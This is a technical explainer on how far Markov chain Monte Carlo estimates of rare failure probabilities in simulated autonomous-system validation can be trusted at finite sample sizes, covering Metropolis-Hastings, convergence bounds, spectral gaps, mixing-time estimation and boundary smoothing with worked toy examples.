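# How far Markov chain Monte Carlo estimates of rare failures in autonomous systems can be trusted at finite sample sizes

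## What is being estimated, and why is the simulation budget a problem?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms for sampling from a probability distribution whose density is known only up to a constant factor. These algorithms move between points in random steps, accepting or rejecting each step by a rule that makes the visited points follow the desired distribution in the long run. Engineers who validate autonomous systems use MCMC in simulation to study failures too rare to turn up in ordinary random testing. They can learn what the failures look like and, by combining MCMC with other methods, estimate how probable they are. The theorems behind MCMC describe its behavior as the number of steps goes to infinity, so they don't establish how far to trust estimates from a validation campaign that may be limited to a few thousand simulator runs.

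### The validation problem

The usual formulation comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021). A *system under test*, such as a car's driving software, runs in a simulator together with its environment. The only randomness comes from disturbances, such as sensor noise, gusts of wind, and the actions of other drivers or pilots. The sequence of all disturbances in one run is the *disturbance trajectory*, $x$, which fully determines the outcome of the simulation.

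$x$ is long even in modest problems. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) simulates a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with six random numbers at every time step: four errors in the pedestrian's measured position and velocity, and two components of the pedestrian's acceleration. The paper's simplest test case, an inverted pendulum under random torques, ran for 5 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so $x$ had about fifty components.

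The *nominal distribution*, with density $\pi_0(x)$, describes how likely each disturbance trajectory is in normal operation. Engineers build it from real-world data or expert knowledge (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). A safety requirement then determines which outcomes are safe and which are failures. One of the survey's examples forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time.

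Most of the methods also need a *distance to failure*, $d(x)$, which measures how close a safe run came to failing. It is computed from the simulation, equals zero if the run failed, and grows with the safety margin. For collisions, the natural choice is the smallest separation during the run. For requirements in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about signals over time), the standard measure is robustness, which is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. Setting negative values to zero gives a distance to failure.

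Corso and colleagues separate three tasks. Falsification looks for any failing trajectory, most-likely failure analysis for the failing trajectory with the highest nominal density, and failure probability estimation for

$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{d(x)=0\}\,\pi_0(x)\,dx ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is one for a failing run and zero for a safe one. The *failure probability* $p$ is thus the probability, under the nominal distribution, that a simulation violates the requirement. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, argue for the probability over mere falsification on the ground that in a setting like city traffic it is trivial to show that failures exist. What matters there is how often they happen and in what proportions. Certification also calls for the number, according to Moss, Kochenderfer and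 colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, who list expensive simulators among the reasons for wanting efficient estimators.

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer also give a toy problem that is small enough to check by hand. A single disturbance $x$ follows the standard normal distribution, and the system fails when $|x|$ exceeds 5. The failure probability is the area of the two tails, about $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$, and the distance to failure for a safe run is $5-|x|$. The problem has two *failure modes* (regions of failing trajectories separated by safe ones), $x > 5$ and $x < -5$, each with half of the probability. Failing draws cluster near the boundary, with half of them having an absolute value below about 5.13.

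The toy problem also shows how sensitive the failure probability is to the nominal distribution. If the true standard deviation of the disturbance is 1.1 but the engineer has assumed 1, the true failure probability is about $5.5 \times 10^{-6}$, nearly ten times the modelled value, and no amount of sampling from the wrong model would reveal the error. Sinha and colleagues state that they take the nominal distribution as given, so all failures lie in the modelled domain by definition. Every estimate of $p$ is conditional on both the nominal distribution and the simulator.

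### Direct Monte Carlo and its relative error

The plain way to estimate $p$ is to draw $N$ independent disturbance trajectories from the nominal distribution, simulate each, and report the fraction $\hat p$ that fail. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive its error in a few lines. Each simulation yields 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent copies leaves the mean alone and divides the variance by $N$. The relative error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, is therefore

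$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} .$$

The product $Np$ is the expected number of failures in the campaign. A relative error of 10% takes about a hundred of them, however rare they are. For $p = 10^{-6}$ the formula gives:

| Simulations $N$ | Expected failures | Relative error | Chance of seeing no failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000% | 99% |
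| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 10% | practically zero |

At one second per simulation, the last row would take a single machine more than three years. Halving $p$ doubles the time needed, so more reliable systems take longer to evaluate.

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that an estimate of a tiny probability is meaningful only if its error is small relative to that probability. With $p = 10^{-6}$, an engineer who runs no simulations and reports zero has an absolute error of only one in a million, but a relative error of 100%. Direct Monte Carlo also returns zero 99 times out of 100 in the first row of the table.

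The remaining campaign in that row produces one failure, so its estimate is $10^{-4}$, a hundred times too high. With 10,000 simulations, $\hat p$ can only be a multiple of $10^{-4}$, so no possible estimate is close to the true value. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) also treats the number of failures as a binomial variable, and uses this to show that a sample size of order $1/p$ is necessary and not an artefact of a loose inequality.

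The great strength of direct Monte Carlo is that, as Beck and Zuev point out, the formula includes neither the dimension of $x$ nor the shape of the failing region. A fifty-dimensional failing region with a fractal boundary needs exactly as many samples as the two tails of the toy problem, provided the probabilities are equal. Methods that try to beat direct Monte Carlo generally give up this independence in the hope of needing far fewer samples. *Safe Start* (2026) describes the usual aim of variance reduction as lowering the variance of a single sample from order $p$ to order $p^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, so that the required sample size depends on $p$ only logarithmically.

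By comparison, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer drew 10,000 samples for the pendulum (10 chains of 1,000) and 20,000 for the crosswalk. These counts understate the computation because each sample from their gradient-based sampler generally requires more than one simulator run. A fair comparison uses the *simulation budget*, which counts all simulator runs, including those used for rejected proposals and gradients.

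### Intervals that hold at the sample size actually used

For rare failures, the error bar can be less reliable than the estimate itself. The textbook 95% interval is $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which $\hat p$ is approximately normal when $N$ is large. With 10,000 simulations and $p = 10^{-6}$, about 99 campaigns in 100 produce no failures. The estimate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true value. The interval therefore contains the true value in about 1% of campaigns, instead of the nominal 95%.

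An interval or bound is *finite-sample valid* if it holds with its stated probability at the sample size actually used. Corso and colleagues get such a bound by applying Hoeffding's inequality to a campaign without failures. For every $N$, if the failure probability is at least $p_0$, the chance that all $N$ independent simulations are safe is at most $2e^{-2Np_0^2}$.

It is also very weak here. Ruling out $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ at the 5% level this way takes about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ safe simulations, whereas an exact binomial calculation needs about three million. An interval can therefore be valid without being narrow. Both calculations assume independent simulations, but successive states of a Markov chain are not independent.

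### Sampling failures with Metropolis-Hastings

Direct Monte Carlo wastes nearly all of its budget on safe runs. It would be far better to draw only failing trajectories, in the proportions in which they occur. That is the *failure distribution*, the nominal distribution restricted to failures and rescaled to total probability one:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{d(x)=0\}\,\pi_0(x)}{p} .$$

Importance sampling draws samples from a substitute density and weights each failing sample by the nominal density divided by the substitute. Beck and Zuev show that if the substitute is the failure distribution, every sample has weight $p$, the failure probability, so a single draw would yield it exactly. But computing this weight requires the denominator of the failure distribution, which Corso and colleagues call "the very quantity being estimated".

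MCMC gets around half of this difficulty, because it uses only ratios of densities and the unknown $p$ cancels from a ratio. The standard algorithm is Metropolis-Hastings. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, apply its simplest form to the failure distribution:

1. Start from a disturbance trajectory $x$ that fails.
2. Draw a random step from a symmetric distribution and add it to $x$. The result is the proposal $x'$.
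3. Simulate $x'$. If the run is safe, reject the proposal and stay at $x$.
4. If the run fails, compute the ratio $r = \pi_0(x')/\pi_0(x)$. Accept $x'$ with probability $\min(1, r)$; otherwise stay at $x$.
5. Record the current trajectory, even if it repeats the last one, and return to step 2.

The proposal rule and the acceptance test together form the *kernel* of the chain. If the proposal density $g(x' \mid x)$ is not symmetric, the ratio in step 4 must also be multiplied by $g(x \mid x')/g(x' \mid x)$.

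The reason it works is a balance of flows. Take two failing trajectories $x$ and $x'$, and suppose that the chain's current state already follows the failure distribution. Moves from $x$ to $x'$ then occur at the rate

$$\pi(x)\,g(x' \mid x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)}\right) = g(x' \mid x)\,\min\big(\pi(x), \pi(x')\big) .$$

With a symmetric proposal, swapping $x$ and $x'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so moves in the opposite direction occur at the same rate and the distribution does not change. This balance describes a chain that has already reached the failure distribution, so we cannot infer from it how soon a chain gets there from an arbitrary failing trajectory.

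In the toy problem, suppose the chain is at $x = 5.2$. A proposal of 5.1 is a failure and has a higher nominal density, so the algorithm always accepts it. A proposal of 5.4 is also a failure, but its density is only 0.35 times that of the current point, so the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.35. A proposal of 4.9 has a higher nominal density than any of these points, but the algorithm rejects it because it is not a failure.

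If the steps follow a standard normal distribution, about 42 of every 100 proposals from 5.2 land in the safe region, and the algorithm accepts only about 15 of the 100. Each of the 100 requires a simulation. An engineer can avoid some of these simulations by applying the density test before running the simulator, as long as the nominal density does not depend on simulated states. In this example, that avoids 43 of the 100 simulations. The safe proposals must still be simulated, because the engineer can't tell that they are safe without running the simulator.

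Two weaknesses already appear in the one-dimensional example. First, the algorithm must start from a failing trajectory, because the density in the denominator is zero at a safe one. Finding a failing trajectory takes a search that uses additional simulations (Lipkis and Agogino use reinforcement learning). Second, there is a gap between the modes, and Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer warn that a single chain in this example may sample only the left tail or only the right one.

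A third problem appears in higher dimensions. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer describe it for a version of the algorithm that draws each proposal independently of the current point. When failures are rare, many proposals are safe and have zero acceptance probability, so the chain hardly moves.

### Why samples of failures do not give the failure probability

Even if the chain delivers a thousand perfect draws from the failure distribution, they do not give the failure probability $p$. An engineer can use them to learn, for instance, which failure modes dominate or how large the typical fatal gust is. But the algorithm is possible because $p$ cancels out of its calculations, so its output does not include $p$.

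In a calmer version of the toy problem, the disturbance is exactly zero in 99 runs out of 100 and standard normal in the other one. This makes failures a hundred times rarer. The same values of $x$ still fail, and their nominal densities all shrink by a factor of 100, so every ratio in step 4 is unchanged. A chain started from the same failing point therefore behaves identically in both versions, and no statistic of the trajectories it records can distinguish a failure probability of $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ from one of $5.7 \times 10^{-9}$.

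The share of proposals that fail doesn't help either, because it depends mostly on the step size. From $x = 5.2$ it was 58%, but with steps a tenth as large it would be about 98%.

Knowing the value of the failure density $\pi(x)$ at any one failing point would give $p$, because $\pi_0(x)/\pi(x)$ equals $p$ at every such point. In one dimension, this can be done roughly by estimating the density from the samples and comparing it with the known nominal density. Lipkis and Agogino mention this approach but add that it does not generalise to the higher dimensions of validation problems. They instead run chains on a continuous family of distributions that leads from the nominal distribution, whose normalising constant is one, to the failure distribution, whose normalising constant is $p$, and add up the change in the logarithm of the constant along the way. Subset simulation also uses intermediate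 distributions, but multiplies a sequence of conditional probabilities. Both methods need chains at several distributions, which must share one simulation budget, and an error in any of them carries through to the estimate of $p$.

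## What do the convergence theorems for MCMC promise after a finite number of steps?

MCMC methods build their estimates of $p$ from averages over Markov chains, so the error of one such average has to be understood first. Let $f(x)$ be some quantity of interest, for example 1 if the failing trajectory $x$ belongs to a particular failure mode and 0 otherwise. Its mean under the failure distribution, $E_\pi f$, is then the share of failures in that mode. A chain that visits the states $X_1, \dots, X_n$ gives the estimate

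$$\hat f_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i) .$$

### The ergodic theorem and the central limit theorem

By the ergodic theorem, $\hat f_n$ converges to $E_\pi f$ with probability one as $n$ goes to infinity, but the theorem gives no error bound. Rudolf (2011) calls it "a qualitative rather than a quantitative result" in *Explicit error bounds for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which lists the conditions. The target distribution must be stationary, meaning that a chain that already follows it continues to do so. The balance of flows in Metropolis-Hastings ensures this. The chain must also be irreducible, meaning that it can reach every region of positive probability from any starting point, and it must return to each such region infinitely often.

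A companion theorem, which also gives no rate of convergence, concerns the distribution of the single state $X_n$. Its distance from the target is usually measured by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004) shows that this distance goes to zero from almost every starting point if the chain is irreducible, has a stationary distribution and does not run in a fixed cycle.

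The Markov chain central limit theorem describes the size of the error for large $n$:

$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(\hat f_n - E_\pi f\big) \to N(0, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{as}}) ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{as}}$ is the *asymptotic variance*. It needs more than the ergodic theorem does. Jasra and Yang (2005) cite two classical sets of sufficient conditions. In the first, the chain is *geometrically ergodic*, so that the total variation distance shrinks at least as fast as a geometric series, and $f$ has a finite moment of order slightly above two. The second asks only for a finite second moment, but the geometric bound must hold equally well from every starting point (*uniform ergodicity*). The share of a failure mode meets both moment conditions, because $f$ is always 0 or 1.

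Galin Jones notes in *On the Markov chain central limit theorem* that if the theorem holds for one starting distribution, it holds for all of them. The starting point therefore has no effect in the limit, but it may still dominate a run of 10,000 steps.

### Autocorrelation time and effective sample size

Suppose first that the chain has already reached its target. Let $V$ be the variance of $f$ under the target and $\rho_k$ the correlation between $f(X_i)$ and $f(X_{i+k})$. The variance of the sum contains $n$ terms equal to $V$ and, for each lag $k$, $n-k$ pairs that each appear twice. Dividing by $n^2$ gives

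$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f_n) = \frac{V}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho_k\Big] \approx \frac{V\tau}{n}, \qquad \tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k .$$

The number $\tau$ is the *autocorrelation time*, and $n/\tau$ is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent draws that would give an estimate with the same variance. The asymptotic variance in the central limit theorem is $V\tau$.

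For a small example, take the two tails of the toy problem and keep track only of which tail the chain is in. Let it change tails with probability 0.01 at every step. (A random-walk chain whose steps have a standard deviation of 10 does so about once in 120 steps.) If it is in the right tail now, the probability of finding it there $k$ steps later is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(0.98)^k$, so $\rho_k = 0.98^k$. The geometric series then gives

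$$\tau = \frac{1+0.98}{1-0.98} = 99 .$$

A run of 10,000 steps therefore has an effective sample size of about 101. The standard error of the estimated share is 0.05, but an engineer who treated the 10,000 states as independent would report 0.005. If each step requires one simulation, 10,000 simulations give the same precision as about 101 independent draws.

The autocorrelation time depends on $f$ as well as on the chain. In the toy problem, the mean of $|x|$ is the same in both tails, so a chain can estimate it well without changing tails. The same run can therefore have a large effective sample size for estimating the severity of failures and a tiny one for estimating the share of failures in each mode.

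### Bias from the starting point, variance from correlation

A real chain starts at one particular failing trajectory, and its early states are too much like that trajectory. This adds a bias, which is separate from the variance above. If the two-tail chain starts on the right, its expected excess share there after $k$ steps is $\tfrac12(0.98)^k$. Averaging over the run gives a bias of about $25/n$ once $n$ is well above 50. The variance column below is for a chain that starts from its target distribution:

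| Steps $n$ | Bias when starting on the right | Standard deviation from correlation | Standard deviation of independent draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 100,000 | 0.00025 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |

The bias falls as $1/n$ and the standard deviation only as $1/\sqrt n$, so in long runs correlation is a larger problem than bias. Users often discard an initial stretch of the chain, the *burn-in*, to reduce the bias. Discarding 200 steps here cuts the bias by a factor of more than 50, but it uses 200 simulations and does not reduce the variance.

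### Geometric ergodicity and its two unknown numbers

Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, defines geometric ergodicity by the inequality

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(P^n(x,\cdot), \pi\big) \le M(x)\,\rho^n ,$$

where $P^n(x,\cdot)$ is the distribution of the chain $n$ steps after it was at $x$, $\rho$ is a number below one, and $M(x)$ is finite for almost every $x$. This looks like a finite-sample guarantee, since it holds at every $n$. But a proof that a chain is geometrically ergodic often establishes only that some $M$ and some $\rho$ exist.

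For geometrically ergodic chains with $M = 1$, the bound $M\rho^n$ falls below 0.01 after 44 steps if $\rho = 0.9$, after about 4,600 if $\rho = 0.999$, and after 4.6 million if $\rho = 0.999999$. The constant $M$ matters less because the number of steps needed grows only with its logarithm. With $\rho = 0.9$, raising $M$ from 1 to $10^{30}$ increases that number from 44 to 700. Until $M\rho^n$ drops below one, the bound is uninformative, because a total variation distance never exceeds one.

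Uniform ergodicity replaces $M(x)$ with a single constant. It is equivalent to a finite *mixing time*, the smallest number of steps after which the total variation distance is at most 1/4 from every starting point. For the two-tail chain, the mixing time is 35 steps. For random-walk chains on an unbounded space, it is generally infinite. For example, a chain started at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$ with steps of size 1 would need more than two million steps to get back near 5. *Nonasymptotic bounds on the estimation error of MCMC algorithms* (Łatuszyński, Miasojedow and Niemiro, 2011) remarks that few algorithms used in practice are uniformly ergodic.

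### A chain that never changes failure mode

The random-walk chain for the toy problem takes normal steps with standard deviation 1. If it starts in the right tail, it can reach the other failure mode only by jumping from above 5 to below $-5$ in one step, because it rejects every proposal in between. That jump is at least 10 standard deviations long. Its probability per step is about $8 \times 10^{-24}$ from the boundary, the most favorable point, and about $10^{-24}$ from $x = 5.2$.

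The expected wait is therefore more than $10^{23}$ steps, which would take over four million years at a billion simulations per second. After a billion steps, the total variation distance from the failure distribution is still within $10^{-14}$ of 1/2.

The chain still satisfies every condition of the ergodic theorem. A normal step has positive density everywhere, so the chain can reach either tail from the other, and in an infinite run it spends half its time in each. But the theorem describes only that limit, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of an estimate after any finite number of steps.

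The output of a 10,000-step run would look reliable. Within the right tail, $x$ has an autocorrelation time of roughly 15, so software that estimates this time from the recorded states would report an effective sample size of around 650. The estimated share of failures in the right tail would be 100%, with a sample variance of zero, so an interval based on the central limit theorem would contain only 100%, while the true share is 50%. Direct Monte Carlo also gives an interval of zero width when a campaign produces no failures, but the engineer at least knows that none were found.

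Larger steps solve the problem in one dimension but not in fifty. If all fifty components of a disturbance trajectory are standard normal, a proposal that moves each of them with a standard deviation of 10 typically lowers the nominal density by a factor of about $e^{2500}$, so the chain would practically never accept it.

### Error bounds through the spectral gap

Some theorems do bound the error at the $n$ actually used, and one family of them depends on the *spectral gap*. A Markov chain turns any function $f$ into a new function, the expected value of $f$ one step later given the current state. Constant functions are unchanged, so they have eigenvalue 1. For a reversible chain (one with the balance of flows described earlier, as in Metropolis-Hastings), the spectral gap $\gamma$ is the distance between this eigenvalue and the rest of the spectrum. It measures how quickly the chain's longest-lasting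 dependence on its starting state fades. The two-tail chain has eigenvalues 1 and 0.98, so $\gamma = 0.02$.

Paulin credits Gillman (1998) with the first concentration inequality of this kind, and proves sharper ones. For a reversible chain that starts from its target distribution, the variance of the average obeys

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f_n) \le \frac{2V}{n\gamma} .$$

With $V = 1/4$, $\gamma = 0.02$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the standard deviation is at most 0.050, almost exactly the true value in the table. If $f$ never differs from its mean by more than $C$, there is also a bound on the probability of a large error:

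$$\Pr\big(|\hat f_n - E_\pi f| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\gamma\varepsilon^2}{4V + 10C\varepsilon}\right) .$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% in the same example gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.19$. The interval of plus or minus 0.19 is finite-sample valid, and it is about twice as wide as the one from the central limit theorem. That is a modest price. (Paulin's current version repairs a gap in the published proof for general state spaces, and now requires an even number of steps there or a slightly weaker bound.)

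To use the variance bound, the user must know $\gamma$ or bound it from below. For the stuck chain, $\gamma$ is at most twice the largest probability of changing tails, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$. The bound is then larger than the variance of a single draw until $n$ exceeds $10^{23}$. The theorem gives the right answer here, but the user can get it only by already knowing about the other tail.

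Starting points cause a second difficulty. Paulin extends the inequalities to a chain that starts from another distribution $q$, at a cost that depends on

$$N_q = \int \Big(\frac{q(x)}{\pi(x)}\Big)^2 \pi(x)\,dx .$$

If $q$ is a single point in a continuous space, $N_q$ is infinite and the extension gives no guarantee. Validation runs usually start this way, from a single failing trajectory. Drawing the start at random from a small neighborhood of failing trajectories makes $N_q$ finite, but still very large when $x$ has many components.

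Rudolf bounds the mean squared error directly and keeps its two sources apart. For a reversible chain on finitely many states, with burn-in $n_0$ and a function scaled so that $E_\pi f^2 \le 1$, he shows that

$$E\big(\hat f_n - E_\pi f\big)^2 \le \frac{2}{n(1-\beta_1)} + \frac{2C_0\,\beta^{n_0}}{n^2(1-\beta)^2} .$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, $\beta$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than the one equal to 1, and $C_0$ measures how far the starting distribution is from the target. The first term is the variance from correlation. The second term comes from the starting point, falls as $1/n^2$, and shrinks geometrically with burn-in. For the two-tail chain with no burn-in, after rescaling, the root mean squared error at 10,000 steps is at most 0.0502, including bias.

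Rudolf also derives a burn-in from these numbers, $\log C_0 / \log(1/\beta)$ rounded up, and shows that it is close to optimal for his bound. This burn-in is 18 steps for the two-tail chain. It would be about 3,420 steps for a chain with the same eigenvalue of 0.98 that starts at a single state out of $10^{30}$ equally likely ones. So a poor starting point requires only a manageable number of burn-in steps if the spectral gap is large and known.

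His results for continuous spaces have a similar form. He applies them to cases where other researchers have bounded the gap, such as log-concave densities on a ball and uniform distributions on convex bodies. In both, the number of function evaluations needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. A log-concave density has a single peak and no separated regions. The toy problem's failure distribution has two tails with an empty region between them, so neither application covers it.

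### Error bounds through drift and regeneration

Łatuszyński and colleagues take another route, which allows a chain to start from a single point. It needs two conditions on the kernel:

1. There is a *small set* $J$ of states from which the chain, with probability at least $\beta$, draws its next state from one fixed distribution, regardless of where in $J$ it was. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to Rudolf's eigenvalue.)
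2. There is a function $W(x) \ge 1$ whose expected value after one step is at most $\lambda W(x)$ when $x$ lies outside $J$, for some $\lambda < 1$, and at most a constant $K$ when $x$ lies inside. This *drift condition* keeps pulling the chain back to $J$.

Each time the chain makes a draw from the fixed distribution, it loses all memory of its past. These moments of *regeneration* cut the run into independent blocks, to which the theory of independent sums applies. The result is

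$$\sqrt{E\big(\hat f_n - E_\pi f\big)^2} \le \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{as}}}{\sqrt n}\Big(1 + \frac{c_0}{n}\Big) + \frac{c_1 + c_2}{n} .$$

The leading term matches the one from the central limit theorem, so it cannot be improved for large $n$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ account for the incomplete blocks at the start and end of the run. All the unknowns, including $\sigma_{\mathrm{as}}$, have upper bounds in terms of $\beta$, $\lambda$, $K$, the starting point and the size of $f$ relative to $W$. Adding a burn-in would not improve these computable bounds, which are tightest when the chain starts where $W$ is smallest.

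Łatuszyński and colleagues tested the theorem on a chain for estimating the mean of 50 normal observations, where they could calculate the true error exactly. At 1,000 steps, the root mean squared error multiplied by $\sqrt n$ was 1.03. The theorem's bound on this figure was very close, at 1.07, with the true constants, but rose to 2.89 when they used only $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $K$. Since the number of steps needed grows with the square of this figure, someone planning a run with the second bound would use nearly eight times as many steps as necessary. At 50,000 steps the second bound was still 2.71, so a longer run did not make it tight.

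An earlier paper, *Rigorous confidence bounds for MCMC under a geometric drift condition* (2009), recommends bounds of this type over visual checks and asymptotic intervals wherever they are available, though it describes its own as "admittedly conservative". A factor of eight would be easily acceptable in safety validation, but finding the constants is harder. Łatuszyński and colleagues write that explicit drift conditions are very difficult to establish in realistic statistical models, although researchers have done so for several families of them. Those models have densities with explicit formulas, whereas the acceptance test in failure sampling depends on where the simulator fails, which is what the engineer is trying to learn.

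Even in the toy problem, where everything is known, the conditions give no useful bound for the random-walk chain with step size 1. If $J$ includes points from both tails, then $\beta$ is at most about $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$, because a draw from either tail would have to be almost equally likely from the other. If $J$ lies within one tail, the chain has to drift there from the opposite tail, so $\lambda$ must be within $8 \times 10^{-24}$ of one. The bound on the mean squared error is of order $1/(n\beta(1-\lambda))$, so with either choice of $J$ it becomes small only after something like $10^{23}$ steps.

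### Learning the mixing time from the run itself

All of these bounds need a number that describes how fast the chain mixes. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, gave the first procedure for estimating that number from the same run with an interval that is valid at finite sample sizes. The procedure applies to reversible chains on finitely many states, and the user doesn't have to supply any parameter of the chain. The width of the interval shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

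The extended paper by Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) also shows how long a run must be to estimate the spectral gap. Their estimator counts the observed transitions between each pair of states, turns the counts into a symmetric matrix, and computes the gap from its eigenvalues. With a refinement that also uses every second, fourth or eighth state of the run, the estimate is accurate to within a constant factor after about $1/(\pi_\star\gamma_\star)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\pi_\star$ is the probability of the rarest state and $\gamma_\star$ is the absolute spectral gap, which also accounts for eigenvalues near $-1$.

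No other method can avoid the dependence on $\pi_\star$. Hsu and colleagues prove that for any estimator that sees at most $1/(4\bar\pi)$ steps, there is a two-state chain with $\pi_\star \ge \bar\pi$ whose gap the estimator misjudges by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8, even though that chain has a gap of at least 1/2 and so mixes quickly. A run that never enters the rare state contains no information about how long the chain would stay there. For example, if a failure mode could contain only one in 10,000 failures, no run of 2,500 steps or fewer can reliably estimate the gap to within 1/8.

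A second lower bound, for chains with $d$ states, is of order $d\log(d)/\gamma_\star$ steps. Splitting each component of a fifty-dimensional disturbance trajectory into just "low" and "high" would give $2^{50}$ cells, about $10^{15}$. The sequence of cells would also generally not be a Markov chain, so the theorem would not apply.

The stuck chain also shows that the basic estimator of Hsu and colleagues needs a list of the states in advance. If the user knows that there are two tails and the run has visited only one, the estimator sets the gap to zero, which is a suitable warning. An engineer looking for unknown failure modes has no such list and cannot in practice distinguish the run in the right tail from a run on a system that fails only there.

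*The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) studies how hard it is to detect convergence when the user can read the simulator's code instead of just observing the run. The user gets a complete description of the chain, as a circuit that maps the current state and some random bits to the next state, along with the starting state, a time $t$, and a correct upper bound on the mixing time. The task is only to distinguish a chain that is close to its target by time $t$ from one that is still far from it at a later time $ct$.

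Bhatnagar and colleagues show that this is hard for the complexity class SZK when that upper bound is large enough relative to $t$. Computer scientists believe that not every problem in SZK can be solved in time polynomial in the length of its input. If the chain must be close to its target from every starting state, the task is coNP-hard, which is stronger evidence against a fast algorithm. Without the upper bound on the mixing time, the task is PSPACE-complete, and harder still. These results apply to every possible convergence diagnostic.

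These results are worst-case, however. They rule out an efficient test that works for every chain, but someone might still prove a useful bound for a particular simulator and kernel. The proof would have to use information about where that system fails, which the states recorded in the run cannot provide.

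## How does smoothing the failure boundary help, and what error does it add?

A simulation yields the distance to failure as well as a pass or fail, but the random-walk chain described so far does not use that distance. Smoothing uses it to give safe trajectories some density, with more for those that came closer to failing. The chain can then move through the safe region, but it converges to a different distribution, so the user has to correct for the difference.

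### What a chain loses at a hard boundary

Every safe trajectory has zero density, so the chain rejects near misses along with all other safe trajectories. In the toy problem, a chain at $x = 5.2$ rejects a proposal of 4.99 just as it rejects a proposal of 0, although 4.99 is only 0.01 short of failure.

Lipkis and Agogino say the resulting density has large discontinuities and plateaus. A plateau at zero has no slope, so a kernel that uses gradients to choose its direction has no direction to follow there. The density is zero in the gap between failure modes, so the random-walk chain could cross it only in a single jump.

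### Smoothing with a Gaussian in the distance to failure

Delecki and colleagues replace the indicator with a normal density in the distance to failure, with mean zero and a small variance $\epsilon$. Up to a constant factor, the new target is

$$\pi_\epsilon(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x)^2}{2\epsilon}\right)\pi_0(x) .$$

The exponential factor equals 1 for a failing run and falls towards zero as the safety margin grows. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the fall steeper and approximates the hard boundary more closely. Delecki and colleagues report that values of $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 worked well on their problems.

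With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a chain at $x = 5.2$ always accepts a proposal of 4.9, because the exponential factor multiplies the density by $e^{-0.5}$ but the nominal density is $e^{1.5}$ times higher. The chain accepts a proposal of 4.5 only about once in 9,000 times. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it always accepts 4.5 as well.

Smoothing also lets the chain start from a trajectory that doesn't fail. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a step from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ multiplies the density by $e^{44.5}$, so a chain that starts in the middle reaches one of the tails within a few accepted moves.

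### Correcting the bias

Even after it converges, the smoothed chain spends part of its time at safe trajectories. The simplest correction is to discard them. Delecki and colleagues point out that their smoothing only multiplies the density inside the failure region by a constant, so failing trajectories keep their correct relative proportions. If the chain has mixed, the remaining states follow the failure distribution exactly for any value of $\epsilon$.

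The other correction reweights each state by the ratio of the failure density to the smoothed density. For the Gaussian smoothing, this ratio is zero at safe trajectories and constant at failing ones, so reweighting is the same as discarding the safe trajectories. The two corrections differ for smoothing functions that vary inside the failure region.

Let $f$ be the share of smoothed samples that are true failures, and let $Z$ be the average of the exponential factor under the nominal distribution. Then $p = fZ$. Reporting $Z$ as the failure probability would overstate $p$ by a factor of $1/f$.

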